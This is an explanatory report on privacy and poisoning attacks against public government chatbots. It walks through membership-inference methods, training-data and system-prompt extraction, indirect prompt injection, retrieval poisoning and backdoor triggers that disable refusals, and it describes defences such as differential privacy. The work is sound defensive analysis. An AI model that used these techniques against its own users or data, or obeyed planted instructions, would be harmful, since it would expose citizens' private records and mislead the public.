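# Inference and data-poisoning attacks on public-facing government language models

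## What a public government chatbot is made of and where it can be attacked

A public-facing government language model answers the public's questions about taxes, benefits, permits and other dealings with the state, usually through a website or an app. The model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Ordinary software passes it the question and displays the answer. The United States launched a chatbot of this kind, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and has Google as its technology partner, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The government wants it to become the first place people go for federal services, according to *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (New Vision, 2026).

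A chatbot that anyone can use is also open to attackers. In an inference attack, they use the model's outputs to work out facts about the data it learned from. In data poisoning, they plant content in the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as they want. In retrieval poisoning, they plant content in the documents or websites that the chatbot consults when it answers. The risk from each attack depends on how the agency built the chatbot, and in particular on who can read each part and who can write to it.

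### The parts, and who can read or change them

The largest part of a public government chatbot is its foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt or use as it is. A developer such as Google or Anthropic trains it mostly on text gathered from the web. This stage, called pretraining, sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text, which is too much for anyone to check by hand. Only the developer, not the agency, can read the assembled dataset, and few developers publish key details of its sources. Adding text to the dataset is much easier, because anyone with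 a web page has a chance of having it included. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Developers then refine the model on example answers and human ratings, which the people who supply them can also poison.

An agency can use the foundation model unchanged or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as ten years of caseworkers' replies to letters. Fine-tuning teaches the model the agency's vocabulary, but personal details from the letters may end up in the parameters of a model that anyone can query. Agency staff and the contractor who runs the training can read and edit this dataset. Members of the public may also be able to add to it, because the complaints they send become agency records, and one person can send a thousand.

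Fees, deadlines and eligibility rules change too often for training to keep up, so the usual design adds retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the agency's documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and fetches the nearest passages. It then gives the model a single text, called the context, that combines those passages, the question and a system prompt. The system prompt holds the agency's standing instructions, such as to answer only from the passages supplied. Users can also add to the context. On America.gov, Oberoi reports, they can upload PDFs that agencies have sent them and ask about the contents.

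Who can write to the document store depends on where its documents come from. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* describes a UK government chatbot whose store takes in only official pages, so a limited set of editors can change it. If a chatbot searches the open web instead, anyone who publishes a page can add text that it may retrieve. It is safest for an agency to treat every passage in the store as public, because a user may be able to extract it word for word with the right prompt.

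A guardrail is a check outside the main model that blocks or rewrites questions or answers. It can be a simple pattern search for card numbers or a second language model that grades the draft answer. The agency or its vendor sets the rules, which users cannot read but can infer by trying different questions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

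Another part of the system is the log of questions and answers, which every user adds to by asking something. A few named staff should be able to read it, but the company that runs the model may also hold a copy, and its terms govern how it may use that copy. According to *Google Gemini*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, Google may use conversations to improve its services under its consumer terms, but does not train its AI on them under an organisation's Workspace agreement. If an agency is on the wrong terms, its logs could become part of the next model's training data.

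### Privacy attacks and poisoning attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output (an integrity violation), extract private information and, for models that generate text, get around restrictions on use.

The two privacy attacks that matter most for a chatbot are membership inference and training-data extraction. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's errors on the examples it trains on, so an unusually small error on a record is evidence that the record was among them. Learning that a newspaper article was in the training data is a minor disclosure, but if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's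 record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training-data extraction gets the model to output passages of its training data word for word, or nearly so. An attacker might type the opening of a document and let the model continue. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers prompted the model with many different openings and then used membership inference to pick out which of the resulting texts were real training data. Attackers who already know more about a record extract more of it.

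Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they change.

- Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything. In an early case, researchers planted spam messages padded with words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter that learned from them began to block real mail.
- Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs, for example questions about one benefit, and leaves the rest alone.
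- A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. With language models, the phrase might switch off the model's refusals.

Availability poisoning is the easiest to catch because it lowers scores on ordinary accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave average scores intact, so an agency that runs a thousand typical questions before launch may miss them.

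Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also report that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The real incidents they document all involved systems that kept learning from outsiders' input after release: Google's spam filter, a malware-detection service, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016. An agency can prevent this kind of attack by not letting its chatbot learn from users. It cannot prevent attackers from poisoning the web text used to train the underlying foundation model, where a successful attack might also go unnoticed for a long time.

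### What the attacker can see

An ordinary visitor to a government chatbot sees only its answers. NIST calls an attack from this position black-box, meaning that the attacker can send questions but knows little or nothing about how the model works. Such an attacker can still extract text by asking for it, since a verbatim passage would appear in the answer. Membership inference is harder because the attacker has to guess the model's confidence from its wording, perhaps by asking the same question many times.

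Some interfaces for programmers also return token probabilities, the probability that the model gave to each token. These make membership inference much more direct. For a passage of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model's average error, or loss, is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model predicts every token with near certainty, $L$ is close to zero. An attacker who can obtain these probabilities for a suspected record can calculate its loss and compare it with a threshold. The public website may hide the probabilities while the vendor's programming interface supplies them to the agency, and in that case the agency can test its model under harsher conditions than the public can.

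An attacker who holds the weights can do all of this offline, with no limit on the number of questions and no record in anyone's logs. They can also examine the model's internal workings or train it further. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box, though many attackers have only partial knowledge. If an agency builds on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters, anyone can get the chatbot's base model without stealing it, but not its fine-tuned version, its documents or its logs. Vassilev and colleagues report that hostile prompts developed on open models can also work on closed ones.

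### Where a leak comes from

Suppose a chatbot prints a citizen's home address. The model may have memorised the address from its training data, in which case it is stored in the parameters. The address may have been in the context, as part of a retrieved document or an uploaded letter. The software may have drawn it from stored logs of an earlier conversation. The model may also have made the address up, or attached a real address to the wrong person. These problems need very different fixes, though people tend to call them all "the AI leaking data".

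A leak from the parameters is the hardest to repair. Deleting the citizen's file from the agency's database doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Retraining the model without the record is the thorough remedy, while quicker "unlearning" methods offer weaker assurance that the information is gone.

A leak from the context stops once the agency removes the document from the store, but until then it is very easy to cause. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A system prompt is therefore a poor place for a password or an internal enforcement threshold. The same requests also work on retrieved documents.

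Chat logs can leak through a stolen password or a poorly designed sharing feature without anyone touching the model, so testing the model won't detect these leaks. The Utah State Privacy Auditor's *AI Can't Keep Your Secrets* (2025) cites press reports of thousands of ChatGPT conversations appearing in Google's search results. For many agencies this may be the most urgent kind of leak, since people tell a benefits chatbot about their debts and illnesses even when it doesn't ask.

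### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from a user or document with no authority to instruct it. It works because the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's question reach the model as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey. In direct injection, the user types the unauthorized instruction. In indirect injection, a third party hides it in a web page or file that the chatbot will later read, and the victim is usually the user. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) rates the technique as a likely increasing threat to US state and local governments.

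Data poisoning changes the model's parameters and persists for every later user, whereas an injected instruction leaves them unchanged and works only while its text is in the context. An investigator can therefore remove the suspect document and repeat the question in a fresh conversation. If the strange behaviour persists, it has another cause, possibly in training.

Reference works disagree about how to classify retrieval poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of a chatbot's document store under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from a widely used catalogue of software security risks, counts tampering with embedding data as data poisoning, along with tampering with pretraining and fine-tuning data. For an agency, the useful distinction is whether the planted text contains an instruction. A page that tells the chatbot to send users to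 a fake payment site contains an injection, and a filter for instructions may catch it. A page that states the wrong filing deadline contains no instruction, and the chatbot repeats the error because the agency built it to repeat its sources.

### What is particular to government

Companies run chatbots with the same parts, but one difference for governments is their users. Oberoi reports that America.gov requires neither an account nor proof of identity. This protects people with sensitive questions, but it also protects attackers. Vassilev and colleagues note that checking identities and restricting abusers can make monitoring more effective. Neither is easy with anonymous visitors. Requiring people to sign in, however, can reduce their privacy. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, users sign in and a code groups their conversations, so the logs can connect one person's questions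 over time.

Government records also differ from forum posts in that people are required to supply many of them, such as tax returns and census answers. If that data leaks, the state has broken an agreement that people had no choice but to accept. The US Census Bureau acted on this risk before chatbots were an issue. After a large study of whether outsiders could reconstruct individuals' answers from published statistics, it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. This method puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.

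A government chatbot's answers also carry official authority. On its first day, America.gov told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. Senator Adam Schiff then quoted the chatbot as "someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A day later it declined to answer the same question, and it was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. Nothing suggests an attack, but outsiders could not tell why the answer had changed, and they would be equally unable to tell if a poisoned source had changed it. Links to the original guidance only partly solve this problem. As Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues, the clearer and more personal an answer is, the more reasonable it is for readers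 to assume that the important interpretation has already been done.

Finally, agencies mostly buy their models. GSA (2025), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal that gives agencies Google's AI tools for $0.47 per agency, and TechRepublic's *GSA, Google Launch Gemini AI Program for US Government* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered similar packages for $1. Few agencies will train their own foundation model when buying one is this cheap. The agency then answers to the public for a model whose training data it has not seen and the vendor mostly did not write.

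| Part of the system | Attacks that reach it | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Data poisoning; membership inference and extraction through the model's answers | Vendor, by selecting and filtering; nobody controls the web itself |
| Fine-tuning data | Data poisoning; membership inference and extraction | Agency, with any vendor that runs the training |
| System prompt | Extraction from the context; override by prompt injection | Agency |
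| Document store | Retrieval poisoning; indirect prompt injection; extraction from the context | Agency for its own pages; nobody for the open web |
| Questions and uploads | Prompt injection | Nobody controls what arrives; the agency can filter it |
| Guardrails | Trial-and-error evasion | Agency or vendor |
| Logs | Theft or accidental exposure; poisoning if a model later trains on them | Agency for its own copy; vendor, within the contract, for the rest |

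## Testing whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on

An agency with ten years of caseworkers' letters has a good reason to fine-tune a model on them, because the letters show how its staff explain the rules to people, but it first has to decide whether it may. If a user of the finished chatbot could work out whose letters were used in training, the agency has disclosed something about those people. That disclosure is far more serious if they wrote to an addiction service than if they wrote to the parking department.

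Before releasing a model, an agency can test it with membership inference, the same method an attacker would use, and count how many of the training records the attack correctly identifies.

### Scoring one record

The attacker starts with a record they already hold or can reconstruct, such as a copy of a letter. In the simplest attack, they conclude that the record was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold.

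Using loss alone to test whether a record was in the training data works badly because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A letter made of standard paragraphs gets a low loss from any competent model, even one that never trained on it. A rambling complaint full of unusual names may get a high loss even if the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) gives this as the reason that attacks which don't correct for predictability cannot reliably separate predictable records the model never saw from unusual records it trained on.

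A reference model corrects for predictability. It is a second model that has not trained on the records, and the attacker subtracts one loss from the other:

$$s(x) = L_{\text{reference}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x)$$

Suppose the standard letter has a loss of 1.3 under the reference model and 1.2 under the target, while the complaint has losses of 3.9 and 3.1. Based on raw loss alone, the standard letter seems more likely to have been in the training data. Subtracting the target loss from the reference loss gives corrected scores of 0.1 for the letter and 0.8 for the complaint, which make the complaint seem more likely. For a fine-tuned model, the natural reference is the foundation model it started from, because the two differ only in the fine-tuning.

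The attacker then compares the score with a threshold. Zero would be a poor choice, because fine-tuning a model on some of an agency's letters makes all of the agency's letters more predictable to the model, including those left out of the training data. A high threshold wrongly flags few people but misses many whose records were used in training.

### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

A stronger attack estimates, for each record separately, what the loss would be if the record had been in the training data and what it would be if not. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, known as shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) on this idea, and researchers still use it as the benchmark for strong attacks. It has four steps:

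1. Train the shadow models so that about half of them have seen the record $x$ and half have not.
2. Compute the loss of $x$ under every shadow model and fit one bell curve to the "in" group and another to the "out" group.
3. Compute the target model's loss on $x$, written $\ell$, and see how likely each curve makes it.
4. Divide the first likelihood by the second, and declare $x$ a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

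$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

If the "in" losses average 2.0 and the "out" losses 2.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, then a target loss of 2.1 gives a ratio of about 20, meaning that this loss is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same measurement finds more members at the same rate of false alarms, provided the two curves are right. Real losses don't follow bell curves exactly, so the attack does somewhat worse in practice.

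Shadow models take a long time to prepare, and they need to resemble the target. In experiments reported in *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), preparing eight of them took about 110 hours. With shadow models from the Pythia family of open research models, the attack found 72% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the target was a larger Pythia model, but only 11% when it was a Llama model, which is from a different family. The agency knows its base model, its settings and the style of its letters, all of which an outsider has to guess, so its own test can be harsher than most real attacks.

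### Why average accuracy misleads

A vendor may report that membership inference against its model is "only 60% accurate" on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. That figure is a poor measure of the risk to any one person. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some users and the second is useless.

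They also ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss. The attack was therefore good at recognising pictures that had not been in the training data, which does not threaten anyone's privacy.

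Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages over thresholds that no sensible attacker would use. The imaginary attack that exposes 0.1% of users with certainty has an AUC barely above 0.5.

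The figure to ask for is therefore the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%. It measures the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging very few other people. On the image classifier, the attack with 60% accuracy found 0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

### What the rates mean for a list of people

The risk depends not only on these rates but also on how many of the people under suspicion were in the data. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the fine-tuning data, and an attack with a true positive rate of 5%. The attack correctly flags 5 of the 100. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so a flagged person has about a 5% chance of being in the data. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it wrongly flags about 10 people, and the chance rises to about a third.

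The attacker can do much better by starting with a better list. In odds form,

$$\text{odds after a hit} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

so anything that raises the starting odds raises the final odds by the same factor.

| People suspected, 100 of them in the data | Hits at 1% false positives | Share right | Hits at 0.1% false positives | Share right |
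|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 right, 99 wrong | 5% | 5 right, about 10 wrong | 34% |
| 1,000 | 5 right, 9 wrong | 36% | 5 right, about 1 wrong | 85% |
| 200 | 5 right, 1 wrong | 83% | 5 right, about 0.1 wrong | 98% |

(The table holds the true positive rate at 5% throughout. A real attacker who tightens the threshold also loses some true hits.)

If an agency announces that it trained its chatbot on letters from people who appealed a disability decision in one county, anyone who knows who lives there can narrow down whose records were used. If the agency used every such letter, no attack is necessary, because everyone who appealed is in the training data.

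Attackers also have trouble setting the threshold because they can't check it against the real training data. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, made the attacker set it from shadow models alone and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that were actually members often fell substantially from nearly 100%, especially for models whose owners had taken ordinary steps against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). They tested image and shopping-record classifiers, so the direction of the result is more likely to hold for language models than its size. They also found that at very low false positive rates, retraining with different random settings changed which records the attack flagged. An agency therefore can't make a model safe by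 deleting the records flagged in a single test run.

### Pretrained models and flawed tests

Membership inference has mostly failed against pretrained models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They attributed this to the size of the training data, which the models had seen only about once, and to the similarity between text that was in the training data and text that wasn't. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles held out of training also appeared in the training data.

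Those five attacks used at most one reference model, so they may have failed because they were weak, not because the models were safe. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) resolved much of that doubt in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and running LiRA at full strength. LiRA did better than guessing, but when models were trained with one pass over a dataset of the usual size, its AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger models leaked more when the team held the amount of data fixed, so the result is less reassuring about very large models.

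Some papers nevertheless report high success rates against pretrained models, and an agency should check how they chose their non-members. Researchers who cannot retrain a commercial model often use text from before its training cut-off date as members and later text as non-members. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested six such datasets with a classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, without using the model. The classifier often beat the published attacks, because a text that mentions a recent event reveals its date and therefore which group it belongs to. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 87.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate by examining a model's internal attention patterns. That figure comes from WikiMIA, one of the datasets that *SoK* marked as likely to have this flaw, so it is unclear how much of it reflects memorisation.

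These results do not show that an agency can safely fine-tune a model on its records. A dataset of 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining, so each letter has far more influence on the model than a pretraining document does. Developers also commonly make several passes over fine-tuning data. When Hayes and colleagues made ten passes instead of one, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797, though the true positive rate at the lowest false positive rates did not rise. They also found that models leak more about examples seen late in training, and fine-tuning comes last. The foundation model is often public, which may give the attacker an excellent reference model.

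### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Recent attacks on fine-tuned models exploit that reference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how fine-tuning changes the loss on individual tokens. On one dataset, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members. The gap is small because the largest improvements come from the subject's vocabulary, which members and non-members share. A few such tokens can dominate the average for a document.

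The attack slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and counts the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original. Each window counts equally, however large the difference. Each test used 10,000 texts from the fine-tuning data (members) and 10,000 other texts. Across eleven datasets, the attack found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, against 5.2% for the best earlier method. On one dataset, it found 2.6% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Cutting the texts from 512 tokens to 64 reduced the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 13.5% to 1.9%, so a long case narrative is at much greater risk than a short email.

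Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts least well, such as an unusual drug name in a patient's notes. They count how many of these tokens get a higher probability from the fine-tuned model than from the original model. They fine-tuned three models on half of each dataset (the members) and held out the other half (the non-members). At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found between 1.8% and 42.5% of members in two collections of clinical notes. For the same small Llama model, it found 42.5% in one collection and 8.2% in the other. The plain loss attack found 31.5% in the more exposed collection. The choice of data affected the results more than the choice of attack, so a published figure is a poor substitute for a test on the agency's own records.

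Both attacks need token probabilities, so someone who has access only to the chat website cannot run them. If an agency publishes the weights of its fine-tuned model for the sake of openness, anyone who downloads them can compute those probabilities and run the attacks.

A visitor to the website could mount the Pop Quiz attack, which uses only the model's answers. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record. They put the questions to models fine-tuned on half of the records, and judged that a record was in the training data if the model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873 across six models and four datasets, and 0.815 on synthetic medical records. Questions about text worked better than questions about numbers.

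Those scores are high for such a simple method, but the paper's headline results do not include the most important measure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. With four options per question, a model that guesses blindly gets two or more right about 26% of the time, which would mean about 2,600 false hits in the worked example. Requiring four correct answers cuts the blind-guessing rate to about 0.4%, but real questions are often easier to guess than that, and the stricter rule would also miss members. The attacker must also know enough about each person to write the questions, and testing 10,000 people would take 40,000 questions, which the agency should notice in its logs. But an attacker targeting one person, such as a journalist's source or an estranged spouse, might need only four questions to raise a well-founded suspicion that the person's records were used.

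Anyone can also attack the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, without querying the chatbot. Developers often publish it so that customers can check their bills. It builds its vocabulary by merging strings that occur often in its training text, so a rare string in the vocabulary is a clue to what that text contained. OpenAI's tokenizers include a token that comes from one Reddit user's data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that train shadow tokenizers with and without a given dataset and compare vocabularies. Against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the two best methods reached AUCs of 0.771 and 0.740. These methods detect whole datasets rather than individuals. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the attack could show that a developer had used an agency's published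 archive but would reveal nothing about the letters the agency later added through fine-tuning.

### Running the test on the agency's own records

Unlike most researchers, an agency can decide at random which records go into training. Before fine-tuning, it should randomly set aside half of the candidate records, so that the records used in training and those held out differ only by chance. It should split the records by person rather than by individual letter, because otherwise the same person's details end up in both halves.

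The number of records held out of training limits how low a false positive rate the test can measure. With 10,000 of these non-members, a 0.1% false positive rate means 10 false hits, which is just enough for a rough estimate. With 1,000, it means a single false hit, and the result depends largely on luck. A small agency should report the attack's success rate at a 1% false positive rate and state that it cannot measure success at 0.1%.

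The tester should run the plain loss attack, the comparison with the foundation model and the window attack, and add shadow models if the budget allows. If the agency or its contractor holds the weights, the tester can also try attacks that examine the model's internals. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes one that moves the model away from a record with one small reversed training step, then measures how far its internal values shift. Its reported gains over other attacks should be treated with some caution because some of the non-members were questions paired with deliberately wrong answers, which a model might treat differently without having memorised anything.

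If too many records turn up, an agency should try the simpler remedies first. Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data weakened the attacks, and results from Hayes and colleagues suggest that making fewer passes over the data would also help. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of a model's loss on held-out records to its loss on training records closely tracked LiRA's success. An agency can compute that ratio in minutes after every training run, and a rising ratio is a reason to stop and test properly.

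A good result covers only the attacks the agency tried, and better ones will follow, as the jump from 5.2% to 14.6% shows. It also doesn't rule out that the model repeats passages word for word. That needs its own test, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two risks.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau uses to limit how much any one record can change a result, works against future attacks as well as known ones. In the usual method, at each step of training, the software computes how each record would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise.

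Jawad and colleagues give the standard definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, $\mathcal{M}$ the randomised training process and $S$ any set of possible results. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person can lose, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure of the guarantee. To see what this means for membership inference, let $D$ include a person's record and $D'$ leave it out, and let $S$ be all the trained models for which the attacker would say "member". The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

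$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so at a 1% false positive rate no attacker can find more than about 7.4% of members, plus the tiny $\delta$, whatever their method or computing power. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, and the formula gives a maximum true positive rate of about 2,981%, which is not a useful limit because no rate can exceed 100%. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula stops restricting attackers once $\varepsilon$ passes about 4.6. A model trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ may still resist every known attack, but the agency would have to test that, as it would for any other model. A vendor that offers "differentially private training" without stating $\varepsilon$ has not said how much protection it offers.

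The agency must also decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single letter and a citizen wrote three, that citizen's protection weakens to roughly $3\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 per letter becomes 6 per person, which is again no useful limit at a 1% false positive rate. People with long and difficult cases write the most letters, so they would get the least protection. The training process should therefore limit the influence of each person rather than of each document.

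Differentially private training is slower and produces a worse model. Jebreel and Sánchez, who regard an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less as meaningful, call the loss of quality inevitable and give it as a reason few organisations use the method. The shrinking and noise most reduce what the model learns from unusual records, which may be the cases an agency wanted to fine-tune for. The loss also tends to be greater with small datasets, because the noise is spread over fewer records. To decide whether to use the method, an agency can fine-tune once with it and once without, then ask caseworkers to grade both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

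### Fine-tuning or retrieval

The agency can often avoid the problem by not training on the records. If the model instead retrieves them from a separate store, they stay out of its parameters, and staff can erase a record by deleting its file. The store can also check who the user is before releasing a passage, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same parameters for everyone.

Retrieval protects personal records only if the agency uses that check. A store of case files behind an anonymous chatbot would be worse than a model fine-tuned on them. The Pop Quiz attack would probably work better against the store, since the software could look up the correct answers, and a user might get the letters themselves. Personal records don't belong in the training data or the store of a public chatbot without sign-in. If users sign in and prove who they are, the software can fetch one person's file for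 one conversation and keep it out of everyone else's.

Fine-tuning then only has to teach tone, format and the agency's vocabulary. The agency can do much of this with published guidance, template letters and sample replies that staff write about invented people. Real letters with the names removed are a weaker substitute, because a rare illness and a small town may together identify someone.

If real letters would still improve the answers noticeably, the decision depends on what membership in the training data reveals about a person. When it reveals little, as with the parking department, an agency could reasonably go ahead if a randomised test shows a true positive rate close to the false positive rate and the contract bars the vendor from reusing the letters for its own models. A good test result is not enough if membership discloses an illness, an asylum claim or a criminal case, because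 people cannot withdraw their letters once someone has copied the model. An agency should keep such records out of a public-facing model unless it can train the model with a small $\varepsilon$ per person and still get answers worth publishing.

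## Testing whether a model will repeat its training data

A chatbot fine-tuned on an agency's parking letters may do well on the membership test and still, after release, print a paragraph from one of those letters, including the writer's phone number. This can happen without an attack if an ordinary question resembles the opening of a memorised letter.

### Three ways to measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made the model unusually likely to produce it. Researchers measure memorisation differently depending on what they assume the attacker knows.

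The usual test assumes that the attacker already has the start of the passage. The tester takes 100 tokens of training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that many language models have memorised roughly 1% of their training data by this measure. The assumption is fairly realistic for government letters, because they tend to open in standard ways and an estranged spouse may know everything in a letter except the new phone number.

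A second measure counts only what an attacker can extract without having seen the training data. It is closer to most real attacks but harder to score, because the tester has to search the whole dataset for each piece of output. Nasr and colleagues count a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens are identical. They chose that length after finding that unrelated news articles shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens, apart from quotations.

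Both measures can miss passages that appear only after several tries. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from the likelier ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability $p_z$ that the model produces a passage in one try. It is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, so 50 tokens at 90% each give about 0.5%. The tester can compute it in one pass, without generating any text. The chance that the passage appears at least once in $n$ tries is

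$$P = 1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

and the number of tries needed to reach a chance $P$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - P)}{\log(1 - p_z)}$$

Random sampling can reproduce much more training data than always choosing the likeliest token. Hayes and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 emails from its training data. It reproduced 1.3% of them when it always chose the likeliest token, and 9.04% with random sampling and unlimited tries. In one case from a larger model, the likeliest-token output diverged from the passage at the 37th token and never returned to it, although random sampling would have produced the whole passage about once in six tries.

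An exact match can still be a lucky prediction, especially if it is short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. It correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the first group and about 1.8% of the second, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Phone numbers and names are far shorter than 50 tokens, so an agency testing for them must also run the test on letters it left out of training.

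### Repeated tries and rate limits

Suppose the model produces a letter's final paragraph once in 1,000 tries. The formula gives a 90% chance that the paragraph appears within about 2,300 tries. The table compares this with other probabilities for a chatbot that allows each account 50 questions a day.

| Chance in one try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance | Time to 90% with one account | Time to 90% with 100 accounts |
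|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 5 days | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 47 days | Under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 461 days | 5 days |

A daily limit therefore slows a single user a lot but does little against someone with many accounts, or against anonymous visitors who can change their network address. The agency can't fix this by tightening the limit. To keep an attacker's chance of extracting the one-in-1,000 passage to 1%, it would have to cut off every user permanently after ten tries, and a genuine user with a complicated benefits question may need more.

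Many attackers will also accept any letter. If 1,000 letters each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being repeated when the model is prompted with their opening words, an attacker who knows those openings and tries each one once has a 63% chance of getting at least one letter.

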